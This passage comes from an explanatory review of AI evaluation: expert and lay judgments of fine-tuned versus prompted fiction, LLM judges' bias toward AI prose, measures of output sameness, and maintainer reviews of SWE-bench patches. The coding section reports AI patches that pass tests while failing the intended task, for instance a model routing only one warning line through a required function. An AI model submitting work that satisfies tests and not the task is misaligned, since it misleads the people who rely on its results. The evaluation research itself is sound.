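The table shows how often the majority chose the AI passage. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the number of pairs (150 for prompting and 90 for fine-tuning).

| Judges and preparation | AI better written | AI closer in style |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 17% (12–24) | 28% (21–36) |
| Lay judges, prompted models | 56% (48–64) | 47% (40–55) |
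| Experts, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 62% (52–72) | 81% (72–88) |
| Lay judges, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 69% (59–78) | 80% (71–87) |

Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI writing in 62% of pairs after fine-tuning. GPT-4o allows the most direct comparison because it was tested in both conditions. Its success rate with experts rose from 12% to 62%, while its results with lay judges did not change significantly.

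Of the three prompted models, experts liked Claude 3.5 Sonnet best and lay judges liked GPT-4o best, so a leaderboard's winner would have depended on which group judged.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon say in their abstract that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, but their figures for prompted models don't support this, since both intervals include an even split. The result is clearer in the companion paper's larger panel, where general readers favoured prompted AI for quality but had no preference on style.

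The companion paper reports these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. It compares the odds of a judge choosing the AI passage with the odds of the judge choosing the human one. If p is the chance of choosing the AI passage, then:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

For experts judging the quality of fine-tuned prose, the ratio is 1.87. Its square root is about 1.37, so p is 1.37/2.37, or 58%. Reading 1.87 as ordinary odds would wrongly give 65%. For general readers, the ratio of 5.42 for fine-tuned prose corresponds to 70%, and the ratio of 1.82 for prompted models corresponds to about 57%. General readers therefore liked the fine-tuned prose more than experts did, 70% to 58%, and the difference is statistically significant. The smaller panel's data could not establish this difference.

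Experts also agreed with one another much more often than lay judges did. After correction for chance, expert agreement on quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 across both tasks for lay judges in the original panel. One lay reader's choice therefore poorly predicts another's, and only an average over many lay readers is informative.

The experts' 62% preference for the quality of fine-tuned prose is the least certain result. The 90 pairs are not independent, because they contain only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones. In the worst case, where the three results for an AI passage always agree, the effective sample is 30 and the interval widens to 44–77%, which includes an even split. The style result would still hold, with an interval of 64–91%. So would the main change, the improvement over prompted models, because even 44% is far above the 17% they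 achieved.

Results also varied by author. The typical gain from fine-tuning was 13 percentage points for quality and 34 for style, but for some authors the AI did worse after training. The gain did not depend on how much an author had written. Chakrabarty and colleagues had two books by the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte to train on and 22 by Haruki Murakami.

### What each group was judging

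In one of the Tulathimutte passages, a man named Kant comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows, expects a disaster and gets mild, kind replies. A human writer told this in plain, direct sentences. The version from prompted GPT-4o compared the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle and ended by explaining its own point. All three experts preferred the human version.

Fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote a much cruder and funnier passage, full of internet slang, in which the replies amount to "a turbocharged Like button". All three experts who compared it with the same human passage preferred the AI's. One praised its idiosyncratic voice for letting the reader hear Kant's own humour and self-deprecation. A lay judge had to reread the AI passage and chose the human one for its simple, clear language.

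Lay judges tended to reward writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and they mentioned emotional impact without saying what produced it. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the rhythm of particular sentences. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. That complaint would be a mistake if the question was how well the text matched his style, but it may be fair as a judgement of quality, because a reader is free to dislike long sentences.

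The instructions for judging quality may have helped the AI, because they listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider, and language models are good at fluency. But experts rejected most of the prompted passages under the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the effect of fine-tuning.

Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning removed habits that experts dislike. AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Prompted passages that looked more like AI to a detector were also less popular. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link, and predictability may be another factor. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that model writing was more predictable than short stories from *The New Yorker* and from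 writing workshops.

### How the writers reacted

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers gave hour-long interviews about the AI passages they or their colleagues had preferred. Many were shaken. One, who had expected to be better at recognising AI writing, was "pretty horrified". Another went back to their own work to look for something a machine could not mimic. Several now saw the value of writing in the process and the intention behind it. One described writing as a way of seeing or thinking that a writer loses by handing the work to a model.

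The writers had these reactions after receiving only examples in which the AI passage had been preferred. Each writer received 15 pairs before the interview. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. Across both conditions, however, the expert majority had chosen the human passage for quality in about two-thirds of pairs. A balanced selection might have caused less distress.

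One writer later worried about having looked mainly for readability and having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. If other experts did the same, a quick comparison of two short passages may not measure what they value in a book.

### What it takes to say that a model writes well

In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says he was most surprised by how much the outcome depended on how the researchers used the models. Expert readers clearly did not think GPT-4o wrote well when it was only prompted, but they judged its prose at least as good as the human writers' after it was fine-tuned. General readers liked the AI prose in both conditions.

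A single score for creative writing would hide these differences, so a claim about a model's prose should state who judged it and whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned. A publisher of popular fiction has good reason to care about general readers, while a literary magazine may care more about the opinion of people like its editors. Prompting is closer to what someone gets from an ordinary chatbot, and fine-tuning shows what a company could get for $81 and a collection of e-books. A tester who only prompted GPT-4o would have badly underestimated how well it could write after fine-tuning.

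### Limits of the experiment

The experiment tested sentences and voice rather than the ability to invent a story, because the description supplied the characters and events and the examples supplied the style. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) note in *Fabula*, a study of a writing tool from Google DeepMind, that writers arguably see style imitation as contrived, because their main aim is to find their own voice. The human writers may also have been poor mimics. Most were between 25 and 35 and near the start of their careers. The experiment never compared the AI with the famous authors' own work, because judges might have recognised it, so beating these imitations does not show that a model writes as well as Han Kang.

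The fine-tuned model also had more help. Its training material was on average 583 times as long as the prompt the writers received, although some writers no doubt knew their chosen authors well. GPT-4o corrected the grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. The researchers generated a new passage when one left out part of the content or copied the original. This help is reasonable in a test of what the technology can produce, but it means that the model and the writers did not compete on equal terms.

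The experts all lived in the United States, and nearly all came from the same kind of programme. One of them said that students arrive having read the same books and that the programme pushes them to write in a very specific way. Some of the experts' agreement may therefore come from their similar training. Editors in Lagos or Seoul might agree with one another just as much but choose different passages than these experts did.

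The judges saw no labels, so prejudice against AI could not affect their judgments, but it could influence buyers in a bookshop. The evidence for such prejudice is mixed at best. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average rating of 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named AI and 4.37 without a label. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only about 250 readers, the study could have missed a modest penalty for the AI label.

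A much larger quiz gives some support to the finding about general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind test in *The New York Times* in March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text. But the quiz had only five pairs of passages, and Claude had picked the human ones, as the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out. Its author found some of the human passages weak. The large number of readers makes the 54% very precise for those five pairs, but five pairs are far too few to represent human writing.

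### Newer models and longer texts

*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) repeated the comparison between levels of preparation with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scripts for short dramas. Five readers judged 15 pairs, each containing a human script and one that Claude wrote using a library of writing skills drawn from 20 novels. They preferred the human script 47 times and Claude's 21 times, with seven ties. Claude lost by a wider margin without the library, so preparation helped again, but this time it did not reverse the result.

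The one professional screenwriter among the readers preferred Claude's script in nine of the 15 pairs, while the other four readers preferred it in only 12 of their 60 comparisons. Nine out of 15 could easily be luck, and two of the readers co-wrote the paper. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that professionals always judge AI more harshly than other people do.

The shortness of the passages is a more serious weakness in the evidence, because 450 words can't show whether a writer can develop a character or keep a plot consistent. FlowingData made the same point about the newspaper quiz in *AI or human writing passages* (2026) and guessed that longer texts would favour humans for now. A translation study, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), offers some support. Its 15 keen readers preferred human translations to AI ones for excerpts of about 8,000 words (30 pages)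 from recent Japanese, Polish and French books. The original author had already supplied the story, though, so the study tests a model's prose at that length and not its ability to invent a plot.

Original fiction of that length is harder to test, partly because many models still struggle to produce it. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) had to request stories of several thousand words chapter by chapter, and dropped some models that kept repeating themselves, stopping early or switching language. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) covers stories of up to 100 pages, but language models did most of the grading.

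Readers of the same long story can disagree about as much as the writing methods being compared differ. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), readers scored 15 long stories written by AI with three methods. On style, the best method averaged 82 out of 100 and the worst 72, but two readers of the same story typically differed by nine points. The study had no human-written stories for comparison.

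Real requests for fiction also differ from most test prompts. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) studied public chat logs and found that people write long, specific requests and often revise them, in one case through 1,811 versions. This effort made the stories' vocabulary only slightly more distinctive.

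## Stories marked by a language model

Chakrabarty and Dhillon needed 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers to compare passages of a few hundred words. A developer can't repeat that for every new model, so many creative-writing benchmarks use an LLM judge instead. Developers also use LLM judges in training, when a model may produce more text than people could read. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that the judges' marks remain proxies for what the developer wants.

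### How the marking works

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with the text, the quality to assess and the required form of verdict. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, distinguish three kinds of verdict: a score for one text, a choice between two, and a ranking of several. The prompt may also include a rubric or an expert's reference answer.

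*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports scores that a language model gave stories on 11 qualities. The researchers asked about each quality separately, because in early trials that covered all 11 in one request, the scores rose and fell together. They told the model to be an objective evaluator and defined the quality it had to score. For surprise, the definition was whether the story takes an unexpected turn or breaks common expectations. The model had to return a whole number from 1 to 5, a justification of up to 30 words and a short supporting excerpt. A 5 required clear, strong evidence, and a 3 meant the evidence was mixed.

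### People and a judge read the same 200 stories

Half of the stories came from a Reddit forum where people write short fiction in response to prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the other half, 20 stories each, from different prompts on the same forum. The 115 human raters, who were academics, students and others, submitted 441 evaluations. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Neither the human raters nor the judge received information about who wrote each story.

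The table gives average marks for six of the 11 qualities.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

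People rated the two groups similarly. The AI stories did significantly better on elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity, and the other nine differences could be due to chance. But the judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story the top mark for creativity, so its marks can't be used to tell which of the five models is the most creative.

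On creativity, the judge's preference for AI stories was no larger than people's, at 0.10 points against 0.11. The judge's preference was statistically significant only because its marks hardly varied. The evidence of bias is much clearer for novelty, where the judge put the AI stories 0.70 points ahead and people put them 0.15 ahead. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judge was a Llama model and none of the five writers was, so it looks more like a preference for AI prose in general.

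Translation may have hidden some differences from the human raters. The website offered every story in English and Italian, and 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading an AI's wording.

The researchers also tried seven statistical measures, but none matched people's marks closely enough to replace a reader. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording does not already appear on the web, correlated at only 0.07 with people's marks for creativity. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, had weak negative correlations with almost every quality. The highest correlation was 0.29, between elaboration and a measure of how repetitive a story's grammatical patterns are.

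### Do the judge and the readers agree on the order?

A judge that is too generous could still be useful if it put the stories in the right order. Tutone and colleagues checked this with Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that the *BenchBrowser* researchers used to compare rankings of models, in a version that allows for ties:

τ_b = (S − O) / √((S + O + T₁) × (S + O + T₂))

S and O are the numbers of pairs in the same order and in opposite orders, as before. T₁ counts pairs tied only in the judge's marks, and T₂ counts pairs tied only in the readers' marks. Here are five invented stories:

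| Story | Readers' average | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 5 |
| B | 4.0 | 4 |
| C | 3.5 | 5 |
| D | 3.0 | 5 |
| E | 2.0 | 4 |

Five stories form ten pairs. The readers and the judge both put A above B. They also agree on the order of A and E, C and E, and D and E, so S is 4. They disagree on the order of B and C and of B and D, so O is 2. The judge ties the other four pairs. τ_b is therefore (4 − 2) / √(10 × 6), or about 0.26.

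On the real human stories, the correlation was 0.31 for elaboration (the highest of the 11), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Without ties, 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers ordered about 62% of pairs the same way, and 0.01 would be no better than chance. The correlation for creativity in the AI stories is undefined because the judge tied every pair.

These figures probably understate the judge's ability, because each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. The average of so few ratings is a rough guide to what readers in general think, so even an excellent judge would score well below 1. Readers may also agree more about detail than about surprise, which would explain part of the difference between the two results. But noisy human ratings can't explain why the judge gave so many perfect marks.

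### What the judge rewards

People who rated a story as creative also tended to rate it as novel, original and surprising. The judge's marks for creativity were most closely linked to elaboration and had no link with surprise. The judge tended to give lower marks to less predictable stories, even for novelty and originality. AI prose is usually more predictable than human prose, so this tendency alone would favour AI stories.

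One possible cause is post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, because it makes a model's writing more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested small models before and after this stage, as writers of very short stories and as judges. Post-training made their stories more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges, so the cause may be something else.

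A similar bias appears outside fiction. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones. But a Qwen model judging overall usefulness rated the human reviews 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means GPT-5.2's review would win practically every comparison. The judge did better on the narrower question of whether a review covered the expected papers, where its correlation with the experts was 0.55.

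LLM judges can also be far too strict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a text counted as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of 150 creative texts passed, because the judge tended to rate the plots as unoriginal. A 4 for originality therefore doesn't have the same meaning across judges and prompts.

### Where judges do match people

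Much of the early trust in LLM judges came from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time in that study, according to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026). Judges do especially well when deciding whether an answer is correct. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the most human-like judges agreed with people at 0.78 to 0.82 after correction for chance, while people agreed with one another at 0.80.

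Some results on less factual work look just as good. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. However, Astra had generated all the ideas, so the test couldn't measure whether it would favour its own ideas over a person's.

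Matching human agreement is also an easy standard to meet when people often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert about which of two research reports was better 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, and the comparison used only ten pairs of reports. When people agree more, the judge may not match them. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) used a task that asks for creative uses of everyday objects. The judge's correlation with two trained raters was between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on the quality being rated, while the raters' correlation with each other was between 0.67 and 0.84.

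All of these figures depend on who supplied the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings varied mostly with the source article and hardly depended on which system had written the summary. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The judge was also the largest of six versions tested and matched the crowd hardly better than the smallest, which was a 64th of its size, so a weak judge doesn't explain the gap.

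The experts are the more useful panel here for comparing summarising systems, because their ratings distinguish the systems. The choice is harder for fiction, so anyone reporting a benchmark's agreement "with humans" should specify which humans.

### Creative-writing benchmarks

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses Reddit upvotes to measure preference. Its test contains 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, and a language model has to pick the one in each pair with more upvotes. The winner was always posted later, so it had less time to collect votes, and the pairs are balanced so that longer stories don't win more often. Llama-3.1-8B picked the winner in 58% of pairs, GPT-4.1 in 70% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 73%.

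This suggests that Tutone and colleagues might have found better agreement with a stronger judge, which they lacked the computing resources to test. But a more capable model isn't always a better judge of fiction. Chen and colleagues tested eight judges on pairs of much longer creative texts, averaging about 3,500 tokens. The judges' accuracy ranged from 51% to 64% and averaged about 58%. GPT-5.2 scored 53%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 62% without its thinking mode and 64% with it.

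A judge's success with human stories may not carry over to AI stories. Fein and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. A judge they had trained on Reddit votes picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 people compared the two. They preferred the story the judge had rated best in 57% of comparisons and the other in 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on the human stories, did no better than chance. Even the trained judge's result is modest, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart.

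Other benchmarks use scores instead of choices. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mark science-fiction stories of about 300 words from 0 to 5 on five qualities. They averaged three markings of each story, which reduces random variation but not consistent bias. They used the marks to compare methods for having several copies of a model criticise one another's drafts. With the best method, a small Llama model's average for character depth rose from 3.41 to 3.96. That gain could come from better characters or from prose closer to what GPT-4o happens to reward.

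### Remedies and how far they help

Detailed rubrics help much more with reports than with fiction. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a rubric raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%, but accuracy on creative writing stayed at 58%. A rubric can list the topics a report should cover, but it is much harder to list in advance what will make a story good.

Having the judge choose between two stories avoids identical top marks, but the order in which it sees them can affect its choice. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two creative texts, GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict in 79% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 in 11%. Testing both orders reveals these reversals, but a consistent judge can still often be wrong. Calculating from the published figures, Kimi-K2.6 was right in only about 57% of the pairs where it kept its verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its verdict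 in 62% of pairs but was right in about 72% of the rest. A tester could accept only the verdicts that stay the same in both orders and have people judge the other pairs.

Training a judge on human choices works better. The best judges that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 pairs of stories agreed with Reddit voters 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge. Training a judge to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%. A literary magazine might want different training data, because these judges learned what one forum's users like, and the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour.

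A judge that chooses between two stories will be right half the time by luck, so training that rewards only right choices can also reinforce bad reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, addressed this by using 12,000 comparisons that came with people's written criticisms, along with 48,000 that recorded only a preference. A second model learns from the criticisms which points a good explanation should cover and scores the judge's explanation:

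explanation score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of correct points in the explanation, u is the number omitted or covered incompletely, and e is the number of wrong points. An explanation with three points right, two omitted and one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 2 + 2), or 0.6. The judge gets this bonus only when its choice is also right. The method improved results on all seven benchmarks the researchers tried, including LitBench.

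A panel of judges helps if their errors differ. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three favour AI prose, they will often make the same mistake, and voting won't correct it.

A more radical approach drops the overall verdict. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) rejects LLM judges for creative writing because they can't reliably tell good writing from bad. It instead uses seven tests of specific narrative properties, such as whether the viewpoint stays under control. On the test of whether a mystery remains unresolved, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored below 8%, while the project's own model scored 32%. An overall mark would hide this weakness. But a story can keep its mystery open and still be dull, so these tests don't replace a judgement of the whole.

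### Measuring sameness

Even a perfect judge of single stories would miss a model's tendency to repeat itself. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. A program converted every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the answers in pairs:

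similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the embeddings of two answers. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

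As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original study's tests. Some of the sameness is therefore real, but the comparison with unrelated requests makes it look much larger than it is.

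Neither study shows whether models repeat themselves more than people do. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a group of people might often choose that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

They also counted ideas directly, which is easier to interpret than similarity. A language model labelled what each of 750 answers from 15 models compared time to. A river appeared in 81% of them. The effective number of ideas summarises such a count:

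N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i. Five equally common ideas give an N of 5, while a 90–10 split between two ideas gives about 1.4. For the 617 answers with only one metaphor, N was 1.86, which is very low for an open-ended request.

Better prompts help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt on 12 topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But N rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording rather than the ideas.

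Variety has to be measured alongside quality, since random words are varied too. *Breaking Homogeneity* tries to make a model's answers more diverse by giving it different personas. It measures variety by counting the kinds of answer, and quality by having an LLM judge rate the answers for creativity and usefulness.

Using LLM judges in training could make the sameness worse. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that LLM judges' marks matched the human ratings less well when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. If a judge consistently gives one of several equally good answers a higher mark, training on its marks will teach the model to give that answer more often.

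## Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

Coding is easy to benchmark because a programmer can write tests for a piece of code and a computer can run them in minutes. But a software project's maintainers also want code that they can read, that follows the project's conventions and that doesn't break anything the tests leave out. Several groups have checked whether code that passes tests also meets these standards, mostly using SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI coding.

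### How SWE-bench Verified decides success

The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, a user's report of a fault or missing feature, which the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

The patch succeeds if it passes every test in two groups that the model never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the patch has not damaged other features. The score is the percentage of tasks where the patch succeeds.

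Most of the repairs are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports estimates that an engineer familiar with the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

### Maintainers review the patches

In an open-source project, a developer submits a patch as a pull request, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, either merges it into the code or asks for changes. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers judged patches from SWE-bench Verified.

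Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the tasks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had already merged. Nobody told them who had written which patch. They reviewed as they normally would, except that they had no automatic checks to run and ignored whether a patch came with its own tests.

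Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 for a side check. In its main analysis, it counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Reviewers differ on matters of style, so even good work sometimes gets sent back. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

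corrected acceptance = share of patches accepted / 0.68

A model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time therefore gets a corrected score of 50%. The test scores don't need this correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

After the correction, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

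The correction is reasonable but rough. It gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The human rate is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, because it comes from only 47 patches. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which are part of their projects, and that would raise the human rate and make the models look worse.

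METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' results were again about half their test scores, so minor objections alone do not explain the gap.

### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

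The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches didn't do what they were supposed to do. Claude Opus 4's code was accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were less serious because the code now passed the tests and was rejected only for its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards, despite a similar test score.

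METR also converted the results into time horizons, here the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
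| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second to Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the models are scored by the tests, but it is level with a model more than a year older when they are scored by the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures in minutes are not very reliable, because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks and METR had to extrapolate.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

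### Has acceptance improved more slowly than scores?

METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. The trend was reversed for scikit-learn, one of the three projects. METR considers the evidence for a slower rise in acceptance weak, unlike the evidence for the gap between acceptance and test scores, which appeared in all three projects.

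Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* takes a more pessimistic view of the same acceptance rates. The blog post compares a rising line, a single step up in late 2024 and a flat line by fitting each to four of the five models and predicting the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The flat line had the lowest average squared error, 0.0100, against 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line. The post concludes that models had not become better at programming for over a year.

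Five models can't support that conclusion. Based on the squared errors, the flat line typically misses by about 10 points and the rising one by about 11, which is hardly a difference. The flat line also has an advantage with so little data because it has no slope to estimate. The five models come from two companies and different price levels, so their release order is a poor guide to what each company could do. The post acknowledges that newer models may have improved and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

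METR researcher Joel Becker expects gaps like this to close quickly. He argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that pace, the best time horizon by the maintainers' standard would grow from 8 to 50 minutes in 8 to 16 months. But this assumes that mergeable work improves as fast as test scores do, and METR could not determine from its data whether it does.

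### Newer models

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that includes maintainers' standards in its scoring. The benchmark comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and listed what they would require of a patch. A patch that misses an essential requirement scores zero. Tests check some of the requirements, and an LLM judge checks others, such as readability.

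In one task, the model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a developer later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made it an essential requirement that all warnings go through the function, so the patch failed.

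Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model at the launch in June 2026, scoring 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which tasks Cognition includes. Lu and colleagues also give no scores for human developers, so there is nothing to compare with METR's 68%.

The most recent evidence on SWE-bench Verified itself concerns the common complaint that models change more code than they need to. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 passing patches from 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

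The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an AI patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. Under a stricter check for useful behaviour that the tests had missed, the developers' share was 4.5 points lower than the models', but that check used the developers' own patches as its reference, which favours them. The newer models don't seem much worse than people at keeping their code to what the task needs.

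Across the 18 models, test scores did not predict what share of the code was needed (the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero). No maintainers read the patches, so the study does not show how many they would merge.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that real projects had merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. This record looks better for AI, but developers choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask it to revise its work. Many projects are also less demanding than scikit-learn.

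Merging doesn't prove that code is good, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that their odds of being fixed later were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of merged human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that were supposed to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the gain, and nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower.

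### Tests that reject good work

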